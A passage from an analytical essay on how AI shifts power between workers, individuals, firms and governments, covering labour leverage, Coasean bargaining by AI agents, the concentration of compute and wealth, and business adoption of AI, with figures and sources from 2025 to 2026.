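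These are analogies, and Trammell grants that nothing may ever replace watching a great footballer. Even if he is wrong about the labour share, a few stars could take most of the remaining labour income. Jobs of this kind would give people only limited leverage. A government could still tax musicians, but a musicians' strike wouldn't stop the trains or the police.

### Votes, property and the power to disrupt

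Retired people are probably the best everyday evidence that people can keep their influence after they stop working. In rich democracies, many of them do no paid work and receive more from the state than they pay in tax, yet politicians are very reluctant to cut their pensions. One reason is that their votes count as much as workers' votes. Another is that many workers have retired parents, and the workers who pay for today's pensions expect to draw one later. If nobody worked, pensioners would still have their votes but no workers to support them, a situation no country has experienced.

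Property is another source of income and standing that doesn't depend on a job. It helps only those who have some, and according to Trammell and Patel, about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Property rights also need courts and police to enforce them. Someone who owns shares in an AI company has a claim on its profits only as long as the government chooses to uphold it, so people can't rely on property to restrain the government.

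Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive even if people lost the leverage their labour gives them. They point out that power can come from being able to disrupt things as well as from being needed, and that technology may give many people the power to disrupt even as it takes away the power that comes from being needed. They argue that just as people started going to the gym to stay fit after machines took over heavy labour, a society could set out to give everyone enough "real power" to demand a say in its laws. They don't describe how it would do this. Their own example of disruptive power is a disgruntled worker who threatens to release a virus, and few people would want a political system to be based on threats like that.

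They disagree most on this point with Drago and Laine, who expect AI to let governments spot nearly every serious threat in advance. If governments can do that, people will lose the power to disrupt as well as the power to withhold work, and will have only their existing laws and institutions. In that case, people would be wise to strengthen those while strikes and taxes still matter, because afterwards they could do little to force a government to accept new limits.

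## How AI could strengthen individuals against organisations

Software that lets an employer operate with fewer staff can also let people rely less on employers, lawyers and banks. Emerson's account of power, in which one party's power over another comes from the other's dependence, covers both cases. For example, a boss has less power over a designer who can easily find clients.

### Cheap expertise

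Electricity, computers, flight and GPS started with governments or the military, then spread to companies and finally to ordinary people. In *Power to the people* (April 2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argued that chatbots had spread in the opposite direction. ChatGPT had 400 million weekly users, and he thought they were getting most of the benefit while companies and governments lagged behind.

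AI could help individuals more than organisations because chatbots know a little about almost everything, but their knowledge is shallow and they make mistakes. Suppose opening a bakery takes four skills: baking, accounts, reading a lease and building a website. The baker scores 9 out of 10 at baking and 2 at everything else, while a supermarket chain employs a specialist who scores 8 in each. A chatbot that scores 6 in all four raises the baker from 2 to 6 in three of them. It may save the chain's specialists some time, but the chain could already do everything the chatbot can do.

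Second, an organisation's work is harder to hand over to a chatbot. Karpathy thought it was difficult to give one all the background on an organisation's old computer systems, security rules, regulators and brand. Mistakes also do more damage. The baker can easily correct the wrong opening hours on a website, but a bad clause in a chain's standard lease may end up in the leases of five hundred shops.

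Karpathy's third reason was inertia, meaning office politics, retraining and bureaucracy. This can only delay the benefit to organisations, because even slow companies eventually change their habits. The other two reasons depend on the limits of the chatbots of 2025. So his reasons explain well why individuals gained first, but give little reason to expect them to stay ahead. The number of users is also a poor measure of power, because millions of tenants may be sending their landlords better letters without getting more repairs.

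### What money bought in 2026

Karpathy saw that the pattern might not last. In 2025, he wrote, Bill Gates talked to the same GPT-4o as everyone else, because nobody could pay more for a better model. He thought this would change "the moment money can buy dramatically better ChatGPT", which could happen through larger models, longer thinking time and many copies working together. Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, works against this by making good models cheap.

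By late 2026, paying more for ChatGPT bought more use and a faster version. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* lists plans at \$100, \$200 and \$500 a month. Only the \$500 plan includes Ultrafast, which runs OpenAI's leading model, GPT-6 Astra, faster. *ChatGPT's \$200 Pro plan is finally coming back* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that demand for Astra was so high that OpenAI stopped selling new \$200 subscriptions for nearly three weeks in September. OpenAI then halved the amount of work the \$200 plan covers, according to *'A new renaissance of creativity'* (Constantin, 2026), though the company said cheaper models would make up for this.

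The amount of AI a buyer can afford matters more for agents than for chatbots, because an agent can work for hours. TrustList's *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) puts the cost of running Anthropic's best public model on a set of test tasks at \$26.54 per task, more than a month of the \$20 ChatGPT plan. The model writes about 98 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, at \$40 per million. A copy writing nonstop would produce about 8.5 million tokens a day and cost roughly \$340, not counting what it reads. A hundred copies would cost about \$1 million a month. The supermarket chain can afford that and the baker can't, even though the list price is the same for both.

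Prices are also falling quickly. In September 2026 OpenAI launched Dots, agents that keep working after their owner closes the app, for people who paid at least \$100 a month. By early December they were available on the \$20 plan, so richer users had them to themselves for only about two months. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) attributes the change to more efficient models, one of which costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks. But it also cites a forecast that OpenAI would burn through \$45 billion in 2026, so investors may be subsidising its users and could stop.

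Some AI access is limited to selected users, whatever others would pay. From April 2026 Anthropic gave a preview of its Mythos model to about 150 organisations, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). It didn't release the model to the public because it was good at finding security flaws, according to South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes two versions of a successor, released in June. Anyone could buy Fable 5, which passed questions on some sensitive topics to a weaker model. Mythos 5 was the same model with some of those safeguards removed, and it went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. By then Anthropic's wider group of partners had grown to roughly 200 organisations, according to eWeek's *Anthropic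 Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*. OpenAI has a similar policy and gives unrestricted access only to vetted security researchers, governments and corporate partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

For most purposes, the public waited about two months and got much the same thing. Anthropic said the safeguards affected fewer than 5% of sessions. The difference has lasted longer in computer security, where it matters for power because people who can find flaws in other people's software can use them to spy or do damage. That danger is also a good reason not to give everyone the unrestricted model, and Joy's fear of small groups with dangerous knowledge applies here. By November, organisations doing security or biomedical work could apply for access, subject to Anthropic's approval.

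A government can also cut off everyone's access to a model. Shortly after the June launch, the United States issued an export-control directive to suspend access to both versions, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic had released new versions by 1 September, when the technology site tbreak reported that only a set of American organisations could use the less restricted one. Open-weight models offer some protection because nobody can recall a downloaded copy, but they aren't as good as the best closed models.

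AI laboratories always have a head start on their customers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's engineers used the new models before release for software projects that would otherwise have been infeasible, and eWeek reports that Anthropic's scientists sped up protein design about tenfold with the unrestricted Mythos 5. Customers can't easily tell how much better the next model is while only its developer has it.

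### When AI is no longer shallow

AI now has the deep skill that Karpathy thought it lacked. Before their release in November 2026, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 solved two open problems in black hole physics and designed three working electronic devices. They also formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, writing it out so that a computer can check every step.

Karpathy's second reason has weakened too. Anthropic's engineers used the models to move a company's software from an old system to a new one, which is the kind of complicated work he thought chatbots couldn't do. Fable 5.2 can also take in a million tokens at once, enough for many manuals and style guides. Reliability is harder to judge, because these successes don't show how often the models fail. OpenAI still makes users approve every purchase by a Dot.

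Organisations therefore have more to gain from AI than they did in 2025, but individuals don't necessarily lose. Suppose the AI scores 10 at all four of the bakery's tasks. The chain's score on leases rises from 8 to 10, while the baker's rises from 2 to 10. The baker gains more, and the chain loses its advantage in expertise. If this matters in practice, we would expect more people to be starting businesses that can compete with large ones.

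But the chain still has its shops, its customers, its records of what they buy and the money for a hundred agents, while the baker has lost the advantage of being a 9 out of 10 at baking. When everyone can get expertise cheaply, it stops being a source of power for experts and the organisations that employ them. Other advantages count for more, and large organisations tend to have more of those. Karpathy's argument is strongest for people who have something else to work with, such as savings, a reputation or a good idea, and lacked only a lawyer and a programmer.

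### Why firms exist

People also rely on organisations to save them the trouble of making deals. In *The Nature of the Firm*, the economist Ronald Coase (1937) asked why firms exist if prices can coordinate production. He noticed that inside a firm, a manager's instructions replace the market. For example, a worker who moves from one department to another usually does so because of an order, not because wages have changed.

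Ronald Coase argued that firms exist because using the market takes time and effort. Buyers have to discover prices, then negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. An employer replaces many of these contracts with one, in which the worker agrees to follow instructions within limits. This is especially useful when the employer doesn't know what work will be needed next month.

Coase also had to explain why one giant firm doesn't produce everything. As a firm grows, organising each extra task tends to cost more and its managers make more mistakes. The firm therefore stops growing when doing one more task itself costs as much as paying someone else to do it. Coase won the 1991 Nobel economics prize partly for showing what the committee called the "significance of transaction costs".

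Coase pointed out that the telephone could make firms smaller or larger, depending on whether it did more to cut the cost of using the market or the cost of managing people. The same is true of computers and AI.

Suppose a bakery chain needs labels for its products. It can employ a designer or hire a contractor for each one. Let $w$ be the employee's wages per label, $m$ the cost of managing the employee, $p$ the contractor's price and $t$ the transaction costs of using one. The chain uses a contractor when:

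$p + t < w + m$

An employee costs the chain \$50 a label in wages, including slack time, and \$10 in management. A contractor charges \$40, but finding and checking one adds \$30 in transaction costs. The employee is cheaper, at \$60 against \$70, so the chain employs somebody. If AI then cuts transaction costs to \$6 and management costs to \$4, the employee costs \$54 and the contractor \$46, so the work moves outside the firm. If transaction costs fell only to \$20, the contractor would cost \$60, more than the employee's \$54, and the work would stay inside.

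The designer may welcome this. A contractor can turn down a dull job and work for several clients, and Coase noted that some small shopkeepers were said to earn less than their assistants, presumably because they liked being their own boss. But the designer also loses a steady wage, and the chain can now compare a thousand designers as easily as the designer can compare clients. In Emerson's terms, both sides depend less on each other, and the side with more good alternatives has the advantage. The chain might also hire nobody and have an AI model make the label for a few cents. A firm with fewer employees doesn't necessarily have less power, since it can sell more than ever while contractors do the work.

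### Agents that search and bargain

*The Coasean Singularity* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) applies Coase's reasoning to AI agents. Learning prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that people keep to them are mostly paperwork and conversation, which agents can do cheaply. The British research agency ARIA has a programme based on a similar idea. In the programme's thesis, Obadia (2026) imagines many agents that each hold one person's private information and represent that person faithfully, which is nearly the opposite of sending everyone's knowledge to head office.

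Individuals have the most to gain from AI when they deal with someone more experienced. A family might buy a home once a decade from people who sell homes every day, and an AI agent trained on millions of sales could make up for the family's inexperience. Many people choose phone contracts that don't suit how they use their phones, and phone companies profit as a result. An AI agent with data on a person's phone use could pick a more suitable contract.

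People often settle because haggling takes up their evening, but an AI agent can hold many negotiations at once, and could start bargaining over a summer rental a year and a half ahead. It could also ask questions that people are afraid to ask. For example, a job applicant may worry that asking about maternity leave will put the employer off. If every applicant's agent asks about everything the law allows, and passes on only the answers the applicant needs, the employer can't tell from the questions which applicants care about maternity leave.

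The evidence so far covers only parts of this. Shahidi and colleagues cite one study in which software that helped people write job applications raised their chance of being hired, and another in which applicants did better when an AI system interviewed them. In the second study, employers were using the AI. The agents on sale in December 2026 do more modest jobs. OpenAI's Dots can watch an internet bill for price rises and look for a better deal, search flat listings, or notice when something their owner bought has gone on sale, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*. These jobs save people money and time, but they don't change who controls the companies people buy from.

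### Bargaining over shared problems

A more ambitious proposal would let agents settle disputes that now go to governments. *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, by Seb Krier, starts from another of Coase's ideas, that a polluter and the neighbours could reach a deal without regulation if bargaining were cheap. Krier wrote it in a personal capacity while leading a policy team at Google DeepMind. In one example, a family whose child has asthma has an agent that asks delivery trucks for a fee to use the street. The truck's agent pays or chooses another route. If a neighbour in labour needs to reach the hospital, all the agents drop their fees.

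AI agents that make bargaining cheaper could help large groups most, because they are the hardest to organise. Suppose a factory could save \$200,000 a year by polluting more, and this would cost 10,000 residents \$30 each, or \$300,000 in total. If joining a campaign takes time and effort worth \$40 to each resident, nobody has a reason to join. If agents can form a coalition for a few cents per resident, the residents can act together.

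What the residents get still depends on who has which rights. If the law gives them a right to clean air, the factory would have to pay them at least \$300,000 a year for something worth \$200,000 to it, so it won't pollute. If the law lets the factory pollute, the residents have to pay it at least \$200,000 a year to stop, which leaves the air just as clean but the residents poorer. If they can afford only \$10 each, they can offer only \$100,000 in total, and the factory pollutes anyway. Krier accepts that bargaining doesn't settle the starting rights, and would leave them to existing law and democratic politics.

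AI agents make it easier for people to act collectively, but they don't give people anything to withhold. Workers whom a company no longer needs could use agents to organise a strike quickly and still win no concessions.

Krier also has to deal with people who hold out for more money. He suggests that homeowners facing a developer each enter the lowest payment they would accept, and software then makes one offer for all of them. He argues that owners wouldn't gain by exaggerating, because everyone gets the same price. But if every owner has to agree, exaggerating can still raise the price. Suppose three owners would accept \$10,000, \$20,000 and \$30,000, and the developer would pay up to \$50,000 each. The common price has to be \$30,000, but if the third owner claims to need \$40,000, everyone gets \$40,000 and the deal still goes through. Krier also suggests taxing the price each person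 claims, which would discourage this.

The state has to enforce all these deals, and nobody can easily enforce a deal against the state. Krier hopes that public records of agreements and automatic audits would make it more embarrassing for rulers to break their word, which would help in a country where rulers still have to protect their reputations.

### Who controls the agent

An AI agent strengthens its user only if it acts in the user's interest. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that people bring with them from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a shop or platform lends its customers the way a bowling alley lends shoes. Amazon's own agent might know Amazon's products best, but it could steer people towards the ones that earn Amazon the most, and Amazon has no reason to make it mention a cheaper shop. Customers may never find out, because they don't see the options the agent leaves out.

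Platforms can also slow or block outside agents. Some have used lawsuits and terms of service to keep AI systems away from their content, and Cloudflare, which manages traffic for websites, has introduced a way for sites to charge for visits by AI systems. Websites have a fair complaint, since they pay for the traffic and the information. But the same tools would let a platform make its own agent the only one that works well.

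Dots come from OpenAI rather than from a shop, so they are closer to the agents people bring with them. But they still run on OpenAI's computers, and in the United States they can pay through OpenAI's wallet. Krier expects people to abandon disloyal agents quickly because there will be almost no barrier to switching. Yet Keverenge's main reason for choosing a Dot over Meta's free rival, Muse, is that it can use what ChatGPT already remembers about a person's work. The longer somebody uses an agent, the more they would have to explain to a new one. Another worry is that advertisers will pay for some free agents, as Shahidi and colleagues expect.

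### Contests between agents

Krier points out that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's, and expects agents to become similarly cheap. Until then, he proposes vouchers that would guarantee everyone a basic agent, much as public defenders guarantee everyone a lawyer. A basic agent would work well for tasks like tax returns, where a richer person's better agent doesn't make yours less accurate, but less well in contests, where the outcome depends on outperforming the other side. Shahidi and colleagues note that if agents perform better with more compute, their price could rise with the stakes, although each extra dollar would eventually improve performance less.

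A landlord with 10,000 flats could spend \$50,000 working out how to negotiate, and it would come to only \$5 per lease, while a tenant who spends \$5 gets only \$5 worth of analysis. The tenant's best hope is a company that offers AI agents and spreads its costs over millions of tenants. Its analysis might well match the landlord's, but the tenant would then depend on another large organisation.

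Agents can also get in one another's way. Suppose 1,000 people are looking for 100 jobs and each sends five applications, so each job receives 50 on average. If their agents apply for everything, each job receives 1,000. There are still only 100 jobs, but employers find it harder to choose well and may overlook anyone who sends just five careful applications. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that platforms may start charging for actions such as applying. A fee would cut the number of applications, but it would be hardest on people without a wage.

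Sellers will adapt as well. Many economists expected the internet to make shops charge nearly the same price for the same product, because customers could compare prices so easily. Prices still differed, partly because firms learned to hide fees and complicate their offers, and they could do more of this to confuse agents. They could also set a separate price for each customer. If an agent reveals that its owner would pay \$900 for a flight that usually costs \$600, the airline has a reason to charge more. A good agent has to keep some of its owner's wishes secret, which is difficult when the company selling the ticket also supplies the agent.

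## Who owns the computing power, the models and the wealth

An AI agent that bargains for a tenant usually runs on chips owned by a large company. Compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models, is therefore a good place to start measuring concentration among the makers and owners of AI, and chips are also much easier to count than influence.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

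Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, made this estimate by converting each type of chip into an equivalent number of H100s, a common Nvidia chip, based on top speed. The shares are approximate because real performance depends on the job and the group infers ownership from company accounts and analysts' estimates.

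The count also leaves out chips smuggled into China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a middle estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* puts the world total at over 15 million, so including the smuggled chips would lower the five companies' share by only about three percentage points.

The developers of the most advanced models often rent their chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five of them used in December 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes who mostly owned it:

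| Developer | Compute used (million H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceX |

The ranges overlap so much that either OpenAI or Google DeepMind could have ranked first. The middle estimates add up to about 6.1 million, or roughly 40% of the world total. Epoch AI likewise concludes that there is a lot of AI compute the top developers aren't using. Google and Meta, for example, use some of theirs to choose which adverts and posts people see. Ownership of AI compute is therefore more concentrated than its use by the leading developers, although those developers may take a much larger share within a few years.

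Some developers rent chips from their competitors, as Anthropic does from Google. In Emerson's terms, Anthropic depends less on Google if it can rent elsewhere, and it does rent from Amazon and SpaceX. A cloud company with empty data centres would also depend on its tenants. But CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) found that chip production had become the main limit on how fast anyone could add compute, and that rising prices might shut out academic researchers. While chips remain scarce, their owners have more bargaining power than the developers who rent them.

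Compute is also concentrated by country. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022, 72% of it has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The Chinese chip maker Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, partly because American export controls limit what it can make.

### Spending and sales

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta made more than \$210 billion of capital spending between July and September 2026, or about \$2.3 billion a day, up 84% from a year earlier (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). For the whole of 2026, Amazon expected to spend about \$220 billion, Google \$195–205 billion, Microsoft \$170 billion and Meta \$135–145 billion. Not all of this money goes on AI chips, but Google said that the vast majority of its July–September spending was on technical infrastructure.

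Hardly anyone else can spend on this scale, and even these four are running short of cash. Their combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital spending, fell from \$209 billion to \$62 billion in a year. According to an Epoch AI analysis reported by The Decoder, infrastructure spending at the five big chip owners was growing by about 70% a year, while their cash from operations was growing by only about 23%. On those trends, spending would exceed operating cash around the third quarter of 2026. In that quarter, Amazon, Google and Meta did spend more than they brought in.

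They can cover the difference by borrowing or selling shares. Alphabet, Google's parent company, recently raised \$85 billion from investors. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". If a chip maker invests \$10 billion in an AI company that spends it all on that maker's chips, the chip maker reports \$10 billion of sales, even if no member of the public has yet paid for any AI. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that such deals make it hard to tell how much real demand there is.

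Market shares among sellers of AI models are harder to work out than shares of compute. Google and Meta earn a lot from AI indirectly, by using it to improve search and advertising, and don't publish that income separately. The newsletter Interconnects counts four substantive providers of closed models, which customers can use only through a company's own service. The six leading Chinese AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to Epoch AI. But revenue overstates OpenAI and Anthropic's share of use, since anybody can download and run many of the Chinese models without paying their makers.

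### Share prices and personal fortunes

In September 2026, the ten largest companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, made up almost 40% of its value, up from 17% in 2015 (Carlson, 2026, *It's a Concentrated World*). Most of the rise had happened by mid-2025, as *In the Shadows of Giants* (Edwards and Didio) gives almost the same figure for that time. It also reports that the share had last been this high in the mid-1960s, so the market has become less concentrated before.

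Not all of the ten largest companies are AI companies. Bianco (2026), in *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets*, counts 41 companies related to AI and finds that their share of the index peaked at 48.7% in October. That is higher than the peak of any earlier boom he compares it with, except the nineteenth-century railways. However, his list is broad and includes eight utilities, which would sell electricity with or without AI.

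A share price reflects the profits that investors expect, and those expectations can change quickly. Alphabet lost \$500 billion in value in one day in October 2026, even though revenue from its cloud business had more than doubled (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Investors worried that AI was taking business away from Google's search engine. Someone who owned 1% of Alphabet would have lost \$5 billion on paper that day.

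These figures measure companies, and researchers know much less about how much AI has changed the distribution of wealth between people. Suppose AI doubles the price of a share. A founder with \$10 billion of the shares gains \$10 billion, a saver with \$10,000 of them gains \$10,000, and someone who owns no shares gains nothing. The founder's shares are still worth a million times as much as the saver's, but the gap in dollars has doubled. To measure AI's effect on people's wealth, researchers would need to know who owns the shares and how much they would have been worth without AI.

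Owning shares also doesn't always bring control. Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes at Meta but owns a much smaller part of the company, because his shares carry extra votes. Savers who own Meta through a pension fund have almost no say, as Coleman noticed of shareholders in general. Broad ownership could therefore spread the money from AI widely and still leave a few people in charge of the technology.

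### How a lead could grow

A company that sells more AI can buy more compute, use it to build better models, and then sell more again. Whether this loop widens a lead depends on how strongly revenue responds to compute. Suppose revenue is proportional to $C^{\beta}$, where $C$ is a company's compute, and each company's compute next year is proportional to its revenue this year. If the leader has $r$ times as much compute as its rival now, then next year it will have:

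$r_{\text{next}} = r^{\beta}$

If $\beta$ is 1.2, so that doubling compute more than doubles revenue, a leader that starts with twice its rival's compute has 3.3 times as much after three years. If $\beta$ is 0.8, its lead shrinks to 1.4 times. A high $\beta$ is plausible if most customers want the best model, and a low one if an almost-as-good model will do or if rivals can copy the leader's methods.

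We have no good estimate of $\beta$, but there is evidence on parts of the loop. The step from money to compute is the best documented. OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, and it has committed about \$50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Some of that money comes from investors rather than customers, so a company that merely looks promising can also buy compute without first earning the money from customers.

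With more computing power, a company can also earn more revenue by selling more output from the model it already has. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for AI output seems to be growing much faster than the supply of computing power to produce it, and Microsoft's finance chief said in October that demand still exceeded supply.

It is less clear how much additional compute improves models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, writes that better algorithms have contributed most to recent gains in ability. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the best available, were each trained with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations. If an H100 does about $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second during training, the compute that Anthropic was using in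 December 2025 could do $10^{26}$ operations in about two and a half days.

A modest data centre is usually not enough to catch up, because the final training run is a small part of the work of developing a model. OpenAI divided its compute in 2025 about equally between research and serving customers, and Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on experiments rather than final training runs. Discovering better algorithms takes compute, which Kaplan still calls "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A rival that already knows the methods, however, needs far less compute than the company that discovered them.

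The last step is from better models back to revenue. Interconnects observes that many people still pay for the most intelligent model even though open models have improved and cost far less. This is one well-informed writer's impression, and it doesn't show how much extra revenue a small lead brings.

AI that does AI research could add a faster feedback loop, in which each model helps to build the next. Suppose two companies each make one unit of progress a month, and one is three months ahead. The leader's AI then becomes good enough to make its research four times as fast, and three months later the rival's AI does the same. The rival is still three months behind, but the gap in ability has grown from three units to 12.

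The delay would grow if the leader kept its best research model private and shrink if it sold that model to everyone, including rivals. Compute also limits how much AI can speed up research. If half of a project's time goes on programming and half on waiting for experiments, AI that programs instantly only doubles the project's speed. More chips would shorten the wait, so faster programming would make owning them more valuable.

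AI already helps with research. Anthropic's engineers, for example, use new models before customers can. The claim that this will give one company a permanent lead is conjecture. METR, a group that tests advanced models, says the abilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

### How close the followers are

The main evidence against lasting concentration is that no company has stayed far ahead for long. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch AI's general index of ability when it was released on 9 November 2026. Eight days later, Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's newest model had roughly tied it.

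Open-weight models, whose numerical parameters anyone can download, aren't far behind closed ones either. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. The average gap since January was four months on the Epoch AI index, or about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

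The gap is probably wider than that in some important areas. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) reports a gap of six to seven months in computer security. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, found four to seven months for recent models, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?* finds, across 17 tests, a gap of four to six months where the questions are public and eight to ten where they are private. Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests may be a better guide. All these comparisons use closed models that people can buy, and the companies that make them may have better ones they haven't released.

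Open models keep prices down, because companies can't charge much for a closed model when an open one does the job equally well. The Decoder notes that open models are much cheaper to run than the older closed models they match, though their safeguards are easy to remove. Most of the money in AI may therefore come from tasks that only the newest models can do, and the leading companies have to keep finding such tasks.

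But training a good open model still takes a well-funded company that is willing to give it away. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-run gap between open and closed models depends more on economics than on ability, because revenue attracts further investment. The Chinese firms behind many of the best open models have much less revenue than their American rivals. If they ran out of money or stopped publishing their models, people could keep using the ones they had already downloaded, but those would soon be out of date.

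A lead in chips doesn't last by itself either. Google says its servers generally have a useful life of six years, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the amount of new computing power sold is doubling every nine months. At that rate, the chips sold in one quarter have about six times the computing power of those sold two years earlier, so an old stock makes up a shrinking share of the total. Elon Musk founded xAI, now SpaceXAI, only in 2023, and by the end of 2025 it was among the five developers in the table. This is encouraging for competition between very rich companies, but it offers little to anyone else. Established companies can also reserve supplies in advance. Google had \$924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026.

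### Many copies of a good model

Even if an open model were as good as the best closed one, or only three months behind, its users might be able to run far fewer copies than a large AI company could. Suppose one H100 can run ten AI agents at once. A small company that rents 100 H100s can then run 1,000 agents. OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, and with half of those it could run 8.7 million agents, or 8,700 times as many. This ratio depends only on the number of chips, so it would be the same if each chip could run one agent or a thousand.

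If the small company and OpenAI both get better hardware, both can run more agents, so the ratio between their numbers of agents doesn't change either. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, nearly twice as fast as raw computing power.

The advantage of having more computing power depends on the job. A baker who wants help with a lease needs one good AI agent, and a million more would add almost nothing. A company looking for flaws in all the world's software, or testing thousands of ideas for a new drug, can use as many agents as it can pay for. Even then, each extra agent adds less, because the easiest flaws are found first and copies of one model tend to produce the same ideas. A small company with a big job can rent more chips for a week if their owners have any to spare.

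## What AI has done so far to large firms, small firms and start-ups

Most companies buy AI, as the baker does, rather than training models or owning data centres, and they compete with other firms that have bought it too. The market for bread could therefore become less concentrated even while a few companies own most of the AI chips.

### Who uses AI at work

The US Census Bureau regularly asks employers whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share who said they used it to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% by late 2025. The Bureau then began asking about AI use in any part of the business, which immediately raised the figure to about 18%. By early October 2026 it had reached 24.6%, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

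Large firms use AI more than small ones. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) charts the same survey by firm size. In the October data, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.8% of those with 20 to 49. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that the 18% of firms using AI at the start of the year employed 32% of workers. Most of these firms used it for only a few things, such as marketing or planning.

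Other surveys give much higher numbers. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for AI by September. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in America, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of their firms used AI. Differences in wording probably can't explain such a large gap, so the surveys must be reaching different kinds of firms. The Census survey is meant to represent all American employers outside farming, but Bonney and colleagues report that only about 10% of the businesses contacted for its detailed questions replied. Firms that are interested in AI may be more willing to answer questions about it.

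Firms that use AI also don't necessarily gain from it. Nine in ten of the executives said AI had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. In the Census survey from the winter of 2025–26, 2.3% of firms said AI had increased their employment and 2.0% said it had reduced it, with similar answers from large and small firms. If AI had barely changed what most firms could produce by early 2026, it had probably not moved many customers from small firms to large ones. A few firms may have gained a lot, though. The executives also expected larger effects within three years, including a 1.4% rise in productivity and a 0.7% cut in jobs.

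### AI and the share of the largest firms

The early evidence suggested that AI helped large firms most. Babina and colleagues (2024) studied publicly traded American companies from 2010 to 2018. Large companies were more likely to invest in AI and grew more when they did, and industries that hired more AI workers became more concentrated. AI in those years mostly meant making predictions from data, and large companies have more data.

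Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026), in *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, repeated this work with newer data and got a different answer for recent years. They used the share of each industry's online job adverts that contained AI-related words as a sign of how much its firms were investing in AI. Across the economy, that share rose from about 0.5% in 2010 to over 2.5% in 2025.

They measured concentration partly by the largest firm's share of sales and partly by the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of all the firms' market shares:

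$HHI = \sum_i s_i^2$

If five bakeries each have 20% of the trade, the index is 0.20. If one grows to 42% and the other four shrink to 14.5% each, the index rises to 0.26.

The economists then compared industries by how much their share of AI adverts had grown. These are the changes that went with a one-standard-deviation larger rise in that share:

| Measure | 2010–2018 | 2019–2025 |
|---|---|---|
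| Largest firm's share of sales | +8.1 percentage points | +0.1 percentage points |
| Logarithm of the HHI | +0.26 | +0.006 |
| Logarithm of the average mark-up | +0.05 | +0.04 |

A rise of 0.26 in the logarithm means the index rose by about 30%, roughly the change in the bakery example. The link almost disappeared in the later period. The sample has only 86 industries, but the margin of error is narrow enough to rule out a link as strong as the earlier one.

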